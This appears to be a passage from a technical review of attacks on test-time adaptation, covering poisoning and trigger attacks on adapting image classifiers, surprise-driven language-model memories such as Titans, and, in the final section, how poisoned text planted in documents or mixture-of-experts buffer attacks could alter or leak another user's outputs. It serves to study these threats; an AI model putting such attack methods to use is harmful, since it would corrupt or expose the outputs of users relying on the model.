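One of the two earlier attacks in their comparison is the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), which Rifat and colleagues designed to raise the error rate on benign images without knowing their true labels. Let $h_i$ be the last-layer features of benign image $i$, and $h_i'$ the same features after the model has adapted to the batch. The attacker changes the malicious images to increase

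$$\sum_i\Big[d(h_i,\mu_{\hat c_i})-d(h_i,\mu_G)+p_i\,d(h_i,h_i')\Big],$$

where $d$ measures distance, $\mu_{\hat c_i}$ is the average feature vector of images with the same predicted class, $\mu_G$ is the average over the batch, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for its prediction. The first term rewards features far from their class average, the second rewards features close to the overall average, and the third rewards any large change caused by the adaptation.

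The table gives TENT's error rate on benign images with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 and a pixel budget of $8/255$.

| Benchmark | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, true labels | Same attack, predicted labels | FCA | FCA crafted on the source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
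| ImageNet-C | 42.3% | 50.7% | 45.1% | 50.6% | 48.6% |

The third term accounts for most of the attack's effect. On its own, it raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C to 33.1%. FCA also works when the victim doesn't update any weights. A model that adapts only its batch statistics had 38.9% error under the attack, slightly more than TENT.

### Why class-wise attacks produce a surplus of one label

Nguyen and Nguyen call the earlier attacks class-wise. Hoang and colleagues describe that kind of goal as flipping the predictions for a victim class to a target class. This description fits neither FCA, which has no target class, nor the targeted attack of Wu and colleagues, which changes the label of one randomly chosen image per batch.

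For a true class-wise attack, the surplus is easy to see. Suppose ten classes are equally common and the model starts calling every cat a dog. "Dog" now makes up 20% of the predictions and "cat" none. One can measure the change with the KL divergence between the attacked proportions $q_c$ and the normal ones $p_c$,

$$D=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is 0.14 here, or 0.026 if only half the cats become dogs. Even an attacker who wants to change only a few images may cause such a surplus, because the model adapts to the whole batch and similar benign images move towards the target label too.

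On CIFAR-10-C, FCA produced a divergence above 0.03 and the trigger attack about 0.006. The trigger attack's divergence is lower partly because triggers are rare. Each test batch has 200 images, half of them from the attacker, and about nine of the other 100 carry the trigger. If eight of those nine move to the target class and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.03 over the other users' images but only 0.008 over the whole batch. An attack that redirected many triggered images at once would also leave a surplus of predictions in the target class.

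### Crafting the images on simulated batches

The attacker has the source model and some images, but never sees other users' images or the model's current weights. The attack rehearses on simulated batches:

1. Draw a batch from the attacker's own images and divide it into three roles. Between 5% and 20% are *victims*, which carry the trigger. Between 40% and 60% are *support* images, which the attacker may alter. The rest stand in for *benign* users' images.
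2. Run the batch through the source model, where the support images affect the others through the shared batch statistics.
3. Compute an attack loss, which falls as the victims move towards the target class, and a stealth loss, which penalizes a shift in the overall distribution of predictions.
4. Adjust the support images to lower these losses, changing each pixel by at most $16/255$ in total.

During the rehearsal, the attacker varies the proportions at random because they can't know the exact make-up of a real batch. After 500 rounds, the attacker adds the resulting changes to real submissions.

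Step 4 is difficult because the gradients of the two losses point in quite different directions. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, optimizing the attack loss alone put 99.3% of triggered images in the target class. Optimizing the sum of the two losses cut that to 50.0%.

### An update that favours the attack

Nguyen and Nguyen therefore start from the gradient of the attack loss, $a$, and allow only a limited correction towards the gradient of the stealth loss, $c$. The update is

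$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon(\delta-\eta\,d^\star),\qquad d^\star=a+\rho\,\frac{M^{-1}g_w}{\sqrt{g_w^\top M^{-1}g_w}},$$

with

$$g_w=wa+(1-w)c,\qquad M=I+\lambda uu^\top,\qquad \rho=\gamma\|a\| .$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector pointing from the direction of $a$ to the direction of $c$, and $\lambda=\kappa(1-\cos\angle(a,c))$ grows with the angle between the two gradients. The algorithm picks the $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes $a^\top g_w+\rho\sqrt{g_w^\top M^{-1}g_w}$, so that the step performs as well as possible on the least favourable mix of the two losses. The matrix $M$ penalizes movement along $u$. When $\lambda=0$, the permitted corrections form a ball around $a$, and a larger $\lambda$ flattens the ball into an ellipsoid.

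Suppose the attack loss has gradient $a=(1,0)$ and the stealth loss has gradient $c=(-0.5,\,0.87)$, so that both have length 1 and the angle between them is 120 degrees. With the CIFAR settings $\gamma=0.5$ and $\kappa=10$, the ball gives the step $(0.75,\,0.43)$, which lowers the attack loss at a rate of 0.75 and leaves the stealth loss unchanged. The ellipsoid gives $(1.19,\,0.42)$, which lowers the attack loss at a rate of 1.19 but raises the stealth loss at a rate of 0.23.

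The accompanying theorem covers only the attack loss. If that loss is smooth with constant $L$ and the step size $\eta$ has a prescribed value, one step lowers it by at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma\xi)^2}{2L(1+\gamma\xi)^2}\,\|a\|^2,\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}\le\xi\le1 .$$

With the ball, $\xi=1$ and the guaranteed decrease at $\gamma=0.5$ is $\|a\|^2/(18L)$, a ninth of what plain gradient descent on the attack loss guarantees. The ellipsoid can improve on that. The theorem leaves out the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which keeps the changes within the pixel budget and could undo some of the decrease. The experiments also use a fixed step size of 0.008 instead of the one the theorem prescribes. The result also doesn't cover the adapted model that the attacker eventually faces.

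### Success rates and the damage to benign images

Nguyen and Nguyen tested their attack against five methods: TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, another entropy-based method. The trigger was either a patch pattern in the four corners of the image or a faint wave pattern over all of it. To compare their attack with FCA, they put FCA's loss into their own rehearsal procedure. The original FCA wasn't designed to put triggered images in a target class, and it did so for less than 8% of them.

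| Benchmark | Trigger | Success, adapted FCA on TENT | Success, trigger attack on TENT | Range over five methods | TENT's benign accuracy, no attack | Benign accuracy, trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | wave | 54.8% | 89.6% | 89.6–95.9% | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | patch | 50.8% | 79.3% | 79.3–93.3% | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | wave | 45.8% | 66.9% | 66.9–81.5% | 45.5% | 27.1% |
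| CIFAR-100-C | patch | 73.0% | 88.0% | 88.0–93.5% | 45.8% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet-C | wave | 92.1% | 96.8% | 95.2–97.0% | 49.1% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet-C | patch | 84.2% | 92.3% | 88.5–92.5% | 49.0% | 20.8% |

SAR was the most vulnerable method on both CIFAR benchmarks, although it withstood Su and colleagues' poison fairly well. Its filter, like ETA's, doesn't keep images out of the batch statistics.

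The last column is hard to reconcile with an attack on triggered images only. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, TENT's error on ordinary images more than doubles, from 26% to 57%. On ImageNet-C the attacked model does worse than the frozen one, which classifies 37.5% of the images correctly. (The frozen CIFAR-10-C network's listed accuracy, 20.6% averaged over all five severities, looks too low to use for comparison, since both of Mirza and colleagues' unadapted networks did far better at the harshest one.)

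The mix of predicted labels can look normal despite these errors. If a model labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, it gets a fifth of a balanced ten-class stream wrong but predicts each class as often as before.

The ellipsoid mostly trades benign accuracy for attack success. Against TENT with the wave trigger, it achieved 89.6% success and 42.9% benign accuracy, compared with 82.5% and 49.7% for the ball. The two had similar KL divergence. A smaller pixel budget might suit a cautious attacker better. At $4/255$, the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time, and benign accuracy was 65.3%.

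The attack's success rate also varies with the network. The CIFAR results above come from a ResNet-32. On a ResNet-50, the wave trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 40.6% against DeYO to 76.1% against SAR.

### The source model and half of every batch

The attacker needs the source model, as in Su and colleagues' attack, and must also supply enough of the images in the victim's batch, which is harder to arrange. The next table shows how the attack's success with the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C depends on the attacker's share of the batch.

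| Attacker's share of the batch | Success against TENT | Success against SAR | TENT's benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% | 95.9% | 42.9% |
| 40% | 60.9% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 34.2% | 42.9% | 72.1% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 17.3% | 75.7% |

Success drops steeply, although Nguyen and Nguyen write in their limitations that it "gradually declines". Part of the drop may come from the rehearsal, where support images always make up at least 40% of the batch. An attacker who rehearsed with 20% might do better.

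If a service mixes requests at random, an attacker who wants half of every batch must send as many images as all the other users together. Chance variation between batches wouldn't help much, because an attacker with 20% of the traffic would average 40 images in a batch of 200 and get 60 or more in fewer than one batch in a thousand. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that the attacker may need to flood the service or influence its scheduling, and they haven't tested the attack with realistic queues. Flooding would be conspicuous even if the predictions looked normal.

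### Detecting the attack without labels

A shift in the predictions is harder for an operator to notice when there are fewer of them, because the labels in a batch differ from their long-run proportions by chance even without an attack. For $K$ classes and $n$ images, this produces an average KL divergence of about $(K-1)/(2n)$, or 0.0225 for ten classes and 200 images. That is almost four times the trigger attack's divergence of 0.006.

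Suppose the operator sets an alarm that goes off falsely in 5% of batches. A lasting divergence of 0.03, like FCA's, would set it off in roughly two thirds of single batches, while a divergence of 0.006 would do so in about 14%. If the operator pooled ten batches, the alarm would catch the smaller shift about 96% of the time. So an operator who knows what the predictions would look like without the trigger attack could detect it by pooling batches.

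The operator rarely knows the true class proportions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate them from a classifier's predictions and its confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for another. Their method assumes that images of a given class look the same as before. Corruption breaks that assumption, and TTA also keeps changing the classifier, so its confusion matrix goes out of date. Lim and colleagues point out that, without labels, skewed predictions may mean either that the model is collapsing or that the data is skewed. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that average predictions are not enough to detect even ordinary changes in class proportions, and combines them with a measure of how much predictions vary within the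 batch.

An operator has a better chance of detecting the attack from the large loss of benign accuracy. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that an operator can't measure accuracy without labels, but *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate it. The method compares the model's predictions with those it makes when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than those of the methods it was compared with. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm also works without test labels, though they warn that it may be too slow where late detection is harmful. Nobody has tried either monitor on the trigger attack, and confident wrong predictions might make both unreliable.

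An operator who checks the model with labelled images would have to mix them into live batches, because a separate test batch would have clean statistics and the check could miss the attack.

### Results against existing defences

MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with a median, reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10-C only modestly, from 89.6% to 78.0% against TENT with the wave trigger. Across both triggers and all five methods, between 72% and 84% of attempts still succeeded. But this test favors the attacker, because MedBN's guarantee requires malicious values to make up less than half the batch, and here the attacker supplies exactly half. FCA provides better evidence against MedBN, because only 20% of its batch was malicious. Rifat and colleagues crafted the images on a model with ordinary BN and still found MedBN largely ineffective.

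Februus, a backdoor defence that tries to remove the trigger from an image, lowered the attack's success rate with the patch against TENT from 79.3% to 51.5%. The attack was much less successful against CoTTA at first, reaching only 13.6% with the wave trigger. Its success rate rose to 41.4% when the attacker added blurring, cropping and flipping to the crafted images, even without optimizing against CoTTA itself. Nguyen and Nguyen credit the initial protection to weight averaging, but CoTTA also uses augmented copies of images, so this test doesn't show which component helped.

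### What stays in the model after the attacker leaves

The attack resembles a *backdoor*, which an attacker usually plants before a model goes into service. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes the common version, in which the attacker adds triggered images with the target label to the training data. The model learns to link the trigger with that label and stays accurate on clean images. *Context is the Key* (2024) notes that an attacker can also alter the weights or the training code. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also includes a category in which the attacker applies triggers only at inference. The trigger attack on TTA also happens during use, but it needs other malicious images in the batch.

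| | Training-time backdoor | Trigger attack on TTA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | training data, weights or code | source model and a large share of the batch |
| When the trigger works | whenever it appears | shown only alongside the attacker's images |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | stays high | falls by 18 to 31 points for TENT |
| Effect of restoring the source weights | none if they contain the backdoor | removes any lasting change, but the attacker can start again |

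Nguyen and Nguyen describe the result as backdoor-like behaviour in a clean model, but they don't test whether it lasts after the attacker is gone. Their explanation relies on shared batch statistics, which the next batch replaces. The published pseudocode computes both losses on the source model without simulating a weight update, so the attack isn't optimized to leave a lasting change.

Some effect could still remain, because all five methods update the BN scales and shifts, and self-training reinforces the model's current predictions. If the model repeatedly assigns triggered images to the target class, these updates may gradually teach it to associate the trigger with that class. With only about nine triggered images in a batch of 200, the association may be weak, and later benign batches could erase it.

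A direct test would run the attack for several hundred batches, remove the attacker's images, and measure how often the model still assigns triggered images to the target class. Repeating the measurement after restoring the source weights would show how much of the remaining effect came from the updates.

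## Language-model memories that change most on surprising tokens

Image classifiers with TTA change during use to stay accurate on unfamiliar images. Some language models also change during use, but they do so to keep information from a long text without storing all of it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design, the transformer, keeps an entry for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. This comparison, called attention, takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Several newer designs replace part or all of these entries with a fixed-size memory made of weights that gradient steps adjust as the text comes in. The rotation-task training of image classifiers was an earlier form of this approach.

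In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) proposed a memory of this kind that changes most on tokens it recalls badly. They call the signal that drives these changes "surprise".

### How Titans updates its memory

The memory $\mathcal M$ is a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or more layers. Each token reaches it as a vector $x_t$, which two fixed matrices turn into a key and a value:

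$$\mathbf k_t=x_tW_K,\qquad \mathbf v_t=x_tW_V .$$

The key works like an address and the value is the content to store there. When the memory receives the key, it should output the value, so the loss is the squared recall error:

$$\ell(\mathcal M;x_t)=\lVert\mathbf v_t-\mathcal M(\mathbf k_t)\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of this loss is the "momentary surprise". Behrouz and colleagues describe it in words as a gradient with respect to the input, but the update subtracts it from the memory's weights, so it has to be the gradient with respect to those weights. The full update is

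$$\mathcal M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal M_{t-1}+S_t,$$
$$S_t=\eta_t\,S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,\nabla\ell(\mathcal M_{t-1};x_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the step size. $S_t$ is a running average of surprise, and $\eta_t$ sets how much of the earlier surprise it carries over. (In the formulas for TENT, $\eta$ was the step size.) The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ sets the share of the old memory to erase. $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ all depend on the current token, through functions the model learned in training.

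The model reads from the memory by computing a query $\mathbf q_t=x_tW_Q$ and taking the output $y_t=\mathcal M^*(\mathbf q_t)$, where the star means the weights don't change.

Behrouz and colleagues motivate the running average by arguing that tokens after a surprising event may matter even if they are not surprising themselves. In the equations, however, the carried-over term $\eta_tS_{t-1}$ consists of earlier tokens' gradients, so it repeats the earlier write and does not enlarge the write for the new token. The running average still helps. Removing it raised the memory's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 27.0 to 29.0 and lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing the forgetting gate hurt performance about as much.

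### A memory that holds one number

In a simple example, a memory has a single weight $w$ and returns $wk$ for a key $k$. The weight starts at 0, the key is 1, and the step size is 0.1, with no running average and no forgetting. For a target value $v$, the gradient of the squared error $(wk-v)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $2(wk-v)k$.

- For a value of 1, the gradient is $-2$ and the memory changes by 0.2.
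- For a value of 10, the gradient is $-20$ and the memory changes by 2.0.

The write is proportional to the error and has no threshold, so even an error of 0.01 produces a write of 0.002. In an appendix, Behrouz and colleagues multiply the loss by ½, which halves both writes and leaves their ratio the same.

If the token with value 1 appears again, the error falls to 0.8 and the second write is 0.16. After ten repetitions the weight is 0.89, and further repetitions change it very little.

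The running average can make a single write much larger. Suppose $\eta=0.5$, and the tokens after the value of 10 have keys of 0, so they produce no gradient. The memory then changes by 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and so on, for a total of 4.0. With $\eta=0.9$ the total would be 20, twice the value it was meant to store. In a larger linear memory, tokens with unrelated keys would have the same effect. Titans can avoid this by lowering $\eta_t$ when the subject changes, if it learned to do so in training.

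For speed, Titans splits the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk against the memory as it was at the start of the chunk. Repetition inside a chunk therefore doesn't reduce surprise. Ten tokens with value 1 in the same chunk would each add 0.2 to the weight, bringing it to 2.0 instead of 0.89. Training presumably leads to step sizes that avoid such overshooting on ordinary text.

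Forgetting weakens all these writes. At $\alpha=0.01$, half of what a token wrote is gone after 69 tokens. At $\alpha=1$, the update erases the old memory at once but still adds $S_t$, so the memory isn't left blank. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, point out that Titans measures the new token's surprise against the old memory before erasing it. Some trace of the earlier text can therefore survive even at $\alpha=1$.

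### Recall error is not improbability

The Titans loss measures the memory's recall error and doesn't include the word's probability. This error can be small even for a word that is improbable in its context, if the memory already returns roughly the right value for the word's key. Common words can also produce large errors, especially near the start of a text, when the memory has stored almost nothing.

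The published update computes a recall error and always writes to memory in proportion to the gradient. Google's own account suggests instead that the model judges what is likely and decides whether to store it. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) illustrates low surprise with the word "cat" where the memory expects an animal, and high surprise with a picture of a banana peel in a financial report. It adds that the model can skip memorizing the expected word.

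The size of a write depends on more than the recall error. Titans scales every key to length 1, so in a linear memory the gradient is exactly twice as long as the error vector. In a deeper memory, the gradient also depends on the current weights, so the same error can produce different writes. The learned step size $\theta_t$ then scales the gradient, possibly to almost zero.

In *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, Swamynathan (2026) tested a small language model that uses an actual threshold, copying a token into a separate cache if its recall error exceeds roughly the 95th percentile. The first version of the paper reported gains of up to 23 percentage points in finding a hidden item. Swamynathan retracted those gains after discovering that an indexing mistake let the models copy the answer from their input. In the corrected tests, no model reproduced the hidden eight-digit number in any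 of 2,250 paired trials.

Part of the failure came from the surprise signal. Early in a text, every token has a high recall error, so the number doesn't stand out. When it appeared a tenth of the way in, the cache held at most 1% of its digits, compared with 49% to 66% when it appeared halfway through the longer texts. Swamynathan suspects that Titans has a similar bias, but it would have to take another form because Titans has no cut-off for an early token to miss. Its early tokens should all produce fairly large writes, and nobody seems to have measured how much of those writes later tokens overwrite.

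### Which weights change, and for how long

In Titans, only the memory's weights and the running average $S_t$ change during use. The matrices that produce keys, values and queries stay fixed, and so do the attention weights and the persistent memory, a set of learned vectors that hold knowledge about the task.

Attention can still affect what the memory stores. In the variant that did best on long texts, the model retrieves from the memory, applies attention to the retrieved material together with the current segment, and writes the output back to the memory. What it writes for one token therefore depends on the tokens around it.

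The Titans paper doesn't specify when the memory returns to its starting state $\mathcal M_0$, or whether several users could share one. Closely related work is clearer:

- Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, start every sequence from the same weights $W_0$ and let the later weights differ from sequence to sequence. Their sample code creates a new memory each time.
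- Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, left short documents out of their training data because packing several into one sequence would have required a reset at each boundary.
- Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, define this kind of memory as specific to one sequence, with the trained parameters fixed.

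By default, then, two users with separate conversations have separate memories. Text from different people would affect the same memory if it were part of the same sequence, such as a group chat or a long document with several authors. An operator could also save a memory and load it for someone else, but none of these papers describes such a service. The Google article refers to "permanent" storage but doesn't describe transferring a memory between users.

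It is unclear whether a longer-lived memory would be useful. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans from the original paper, which came without code and left several details open. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the memory on news articles for 50 passes. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, then slowly fell with further training. They suggest this may be because the fixed keys and values no longer suit a memory that keeps changing. The model was small and guessed only about 5.5% of masked words correctly in their main test, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

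These models also normalize differently from the image classifiers. Titans scales each key and query to length 1, separately for each token. The memories of Sun and colleagues contain layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance over the features of one token. Tandon and colleagues freeze their normalization layers during use. None of the three papers describes batch normalization, so their normalization doesn't mix statistics from different users' texts.

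### TTT layers and end-to-end training

The memories in Sun and colleagues' 2024 paper, called TTT layers, came before Titans and use the same squared recall error. The update is simpler:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t).$$

Test-time training (TTT) layers have no running average of surprise and no forgetting gate, so an old write lasts until later writes change it. The step size depends on the token and can act as a gate on each write. In the Titans experiments, a TTT model found none of the hidden items in the hardest retrieval test at 16,000 tokens, while the Titans memory without attention found 80.6%.

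If the memory is a single matrix, the gradient step has a closed form called the delta rule. DeltaNet uses this rule alone, and Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues show that the Titans update becomes Gated DeltaNet when the memory is a matrix and $\eta_t=0$. The one-number example therefore also describes these models, apart from the factor of ½.

In Tandon and colleagues' model, by contrast, a surprising token is an improbable one. The model has no separate recall task. It takes gradient steps on its ordinary training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

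With next-token cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, so it can't exceed 1. If $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9, but this gradient rises only from 0.90 to 0.999. The gradient of squared recall error has no such limit. Even with cross-entropy, the limit doesn't apply to gradients on the weights, and Tandon and colleagues warn that steps based on single tokens can still make gradients explode. They average each step over about 1,000 tokens, which also dilutes the effect of any one token.

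This design updates much more of the network than a TTT layer does. It updates the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks, which in a model with 760 million parameters makes the memory about five times as large as in a comparable design with a recall loss. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that never changes, to protect what the model learned in training. The model's own output also changes the memory, because the model makes another update whenever its generated text fills a batch.

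On texts of 128,000 tokens, the three-billion-parameter version of this model predicted text at least as well as a full-attention model and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was far worse at exact recall. In three tests of recalling a hidden item, it succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 64% to 99% for full attention. A memory can apparently retain information that helps predict later text but lose a specific detail, such as a number.

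### Losses that limit the effect of outliers

Squared error is sensitive to outliers, and *It's All Connected* explores alternatives. The paper presents MIRAS, a framework that describes a memory by its structure, loss, optimizer and rule for retaining old content. It uses the framework to develop three new models, YAAD, MONETA and MEMORA.

YAAD is the one meant to resist outliers. It uses a version of the Huber loss, which for a recall error $a$ is

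$$\mathcal H(a)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12a^2 & |a|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta\,(|a|-\tfrac12\delta) & |a|>\delta .\end{cases}$$

The gradient of the Huber loss grows with the error up to $\delta$ and stays at $\delta$ for larger errors. The table shows the first write to the one-number memory under different losses, with $\delta=1$ for the Huber loss.

| Loss | Value 1 | Value 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Titans) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
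| Half the squared error (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Huber (YAAD) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cubed error (MONETA, before rescaling) | 0.3 | 30 |

With the Huber loss, the extreme value changes the weight no more than the ordinary one does. But the limit applies to each token separately, so repeated tokens can still add up to a large change. Without forgetting, 90 tokens with value 10 would bring the weight to 9.

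YAAD computes $\delta_t$ from the current token, so the limit is not a fixed guarantee either. A token with a large error might come with a large $\delta_t$. Making $\delta$ independent of the input lowered the model's average benchmark score from 54.0 to 52.2. Removing the part of the loss that handles large errors lowered it to 53.0, so the protection doesn't hurt performance on ordinary text and seems to improve it slightly. The experiments cover language modelling and retrieval. They don't test the model on text with planted outliers, which would show how well the loss limits their effect, as Behrouz and colleagues intended.

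MONETA, by contrast, uses a loss that raises errors to the third power, so the value of 10 changes the memory a hundred times as much as the value of 1. The model then rescales the whole memory according to the memory's size, which limits the total but would still let a huge write crowd out the rest. Behrouz and colleagues nevertheless call this loss more robust to noise, because MONETA did best when the hidden item sat in meaningless filler text. This is weak evidence, because filler text is not the same as extreme values and MONETA's lead was small. At 8,000 tokens it scored 98.8% on this test, while DeltaNet, which uses squared error, scored 98.6%.

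MEMORA keeps the squared-error loss but passes the updated weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and fixes their sum. A token therefore can't increase the total weight, but a large gradient could still move most of it to a few entries.

### Models since Titans, and signs of deployment

*Mela* (2026) still starts with the same kind of neural memory as Titans, including the momentum term in its update and the interpretation of the gradient as surprise.

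*Nested Learning* (2025) introduces HOPE, a model that learns to modify its own update rule. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the idea to images, HOPE couples five memories that store content, produce the keys and values, and control the learning rate and retention. In Titans, the keys, values, learning rate and retention are produced by parts that stay fixed or follow fixed functions of the current token, whereas in HOPE earlier input can change how the model handles later input. The unconstrained update was unstable on images, so *VisionHOPE* adds a way to control the step size.

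*GradMem* (2026) updates only a small set of memory vectors, taking a few gradient steps for each text, and leaves all the model's weights unchanged.

Other work keeps the same update and changes the training. Kim and Kothari trained models on questions about a simulated world, each asked at least 4,096 tokens after the relevant event. For instance, if a key moves from the pantry to the bedroom, the model must answer "bedroom" when asked much later where the key is. One model with 760 million parameters scored 31.1% on a separate test of facts scattered through long texts, compared with 25.6% when trained on the events alone. Kim and Kothari can't tell how much of this gain comes from the delay and how much from practice at answering questions. Either way, what a memory retains depends heavily on the fixed weights around it, not just on how surprising each token was.

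There is little evidence that Titans is used outside research. Google's December 2025 article reports benchmark results and names no product. The simpler matrix memories have come closer to practical use. Tandon and colleagues cite Kimi Linear, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a large-scale test of one of these, Gated DeltaNet.

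## Which attack results carry over to surprise-driven memory

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that feeds poisoned text to Titans, a TTT layer or any of the MIRAS models. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write that the poisoning known from image models remains largely unexplored for language-model safety. Anyone testing Titans would first have to rebuild it, as Di Nepi and colleagues did.

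Every verdict on these memories is therefore inferred from their published update rules. The last column of the table shows any related tests on other kinds of language models.

| Image result | Condition, and whether the memory meets it | Verdict for the memory | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through batch statistics, including the trigger attack | features normalized across users: no | does not carry over (inferred) | yes, on shared routing |
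| Poisoning of TTT | lasting gradient steps on untrusted input: yes, within a sequence | carries over (inferred) | yes, on prompts that update weights |
| High-entropy poison | learning by lowering entropy: no | high recall error replaces it (inferred) | none found |
| Entropy filter as a defence | the useful inputs are the confident ones: no | does not carry over (inferred) | yes, on selecting improbable text |
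| RIP | learning from the model's own answers: mostly no | mostly does not carry over (inferred) | yes, on learning by majority vote |
| Recovery after poisoning | forgetting or corrective input: yes | carries over, at a speed that varies (inferred) | partly, on a recurrent model |
| Harm to other users | one adapting model for everyone: not by default | only if users share a memory (inferred) | yes, on stored text |

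### Batch statistics and per-token normalization

The Distribution Invading Attack works because batch normalization averages each feature over images from different users. Language models usually normalize each token separately. The MIRAS models, which Behrouz and colleagues describe in *It's All Connected*, use RMSNorm between layers. For a token with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ and learned scales $g_i$, it computes

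$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\epsilon}} .$$

The sum runs over the features of one token, so it includes no text from other users. The derivative of one user's output with respect to another user's input, which the attack relies on, is therefore exactly zero. Titans also scales its keys and queries token by token. This rules out both the route that Wu and colleagues exploited and the trigger attack of Nguyen and Nguyen, which relies on the same shared statistics.

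Users can still affect one another within a batch if the model has mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert may process. With $n$ experts, $k$ experts per token, $B$ sequences of $T$ tokens and a slack factor $C$, the limit is

$$B_e=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right).$$

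When an expert is full, the layer drops later tokens or sends them elsewhere. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) used this limit to change another user's answer. They tested Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, and limited each expert to 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch. The attacker controlled seven of the eight sequences and placed the victim's sequence, a request to solve 1+1, last in the queue. The attack needs no gradients. It replaces random tokens in the attacker's sequences and keeps the changes that make the right answer less likely.

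Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. After about 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, the layer dropped one of the victim's tokens, and "1" became the most likely answer.

The set-up heavily favoured the attacker. The attacker's random starting tokens already took 37 of the 38 places in that expert, so the search had to displace only one token. The attack failed when the victim came first in the batch, when the batch order was randomized, and when each expert could hold at least half of the batch. Mixtral's default version doesn't limit how many tokens an expert can hold and isn't vulnerable.

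The same buffers can also leak text. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attacker who fills an expert's buffer until one place is left, submits a guess at the victim's next token, and uses their own output to check whether the guess was right.

Titans doesn't use mixture-of-experts layers. But if a surprise-driven memory came after one, a dropped token would change the key and value that the memory stores, and the error would remain after the batch ends. Nobody has tested this combination.

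### Poisoning through gradient steps on text

The attack on TTT by Cong and colleagues is the closest match to an attack on surprise-driven memory. Online TTT takes a gradient step on each image and keeps the result, and a surprise-driven memory does the same with tokens. The main difference is that all users shared the image model's weights, while a memory by default serves one sequence. The attacker therefore has to get text into the victim's sequence, for instance through a web page or a contract that the victim asks the model to summarize.

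For a linear memory $M$, one can work out what a poisoned token does to a later question. Ignore momentum and forgetting, and let the token have key $k$ and value $v$. The memory's output for a later query $q$ then changes by

$$\Delta y=2\theta\,(k^\top q)\,(v-Mk),$$

where $\theta$ is the step size. Keys and queries have length 1, so $k^\top q$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With a recall error of length 10 and $\theta=0.1$, the output moves by 2 if the query matches the key, by 0.6 if the cosine is 0.3, and not at all if the two are perpendicular.

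This suggests a different pattern of damage than in images. The poison against TTT altered a feature stem that every image passes through, whereas a poisoned token in a linear memory mainly affects questions about similar things. An attacker would need many tokens with different keys to ruin everything the model remembers, but may need only a few to change a single fact. The trigger attack aimed for roughly this kind of targeted change, though it also harmed many ordinary predictions. In a deeper memory the writes overlap more, so the damage would be less confined to similar questions.

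An attacker may also know more about the state of a surprise-driven memory than about that of an adapting image classifier. Su and colleagues objected that an attacker can't follow a model that keeps adapting to other people's images. A private memory, however, depends only on its starting weights and the text it has read so far. If the model is public and the attacker's document comes first, the attacker can compute the memory's exact state, but can only estimate it if text from the victim comes earlier.

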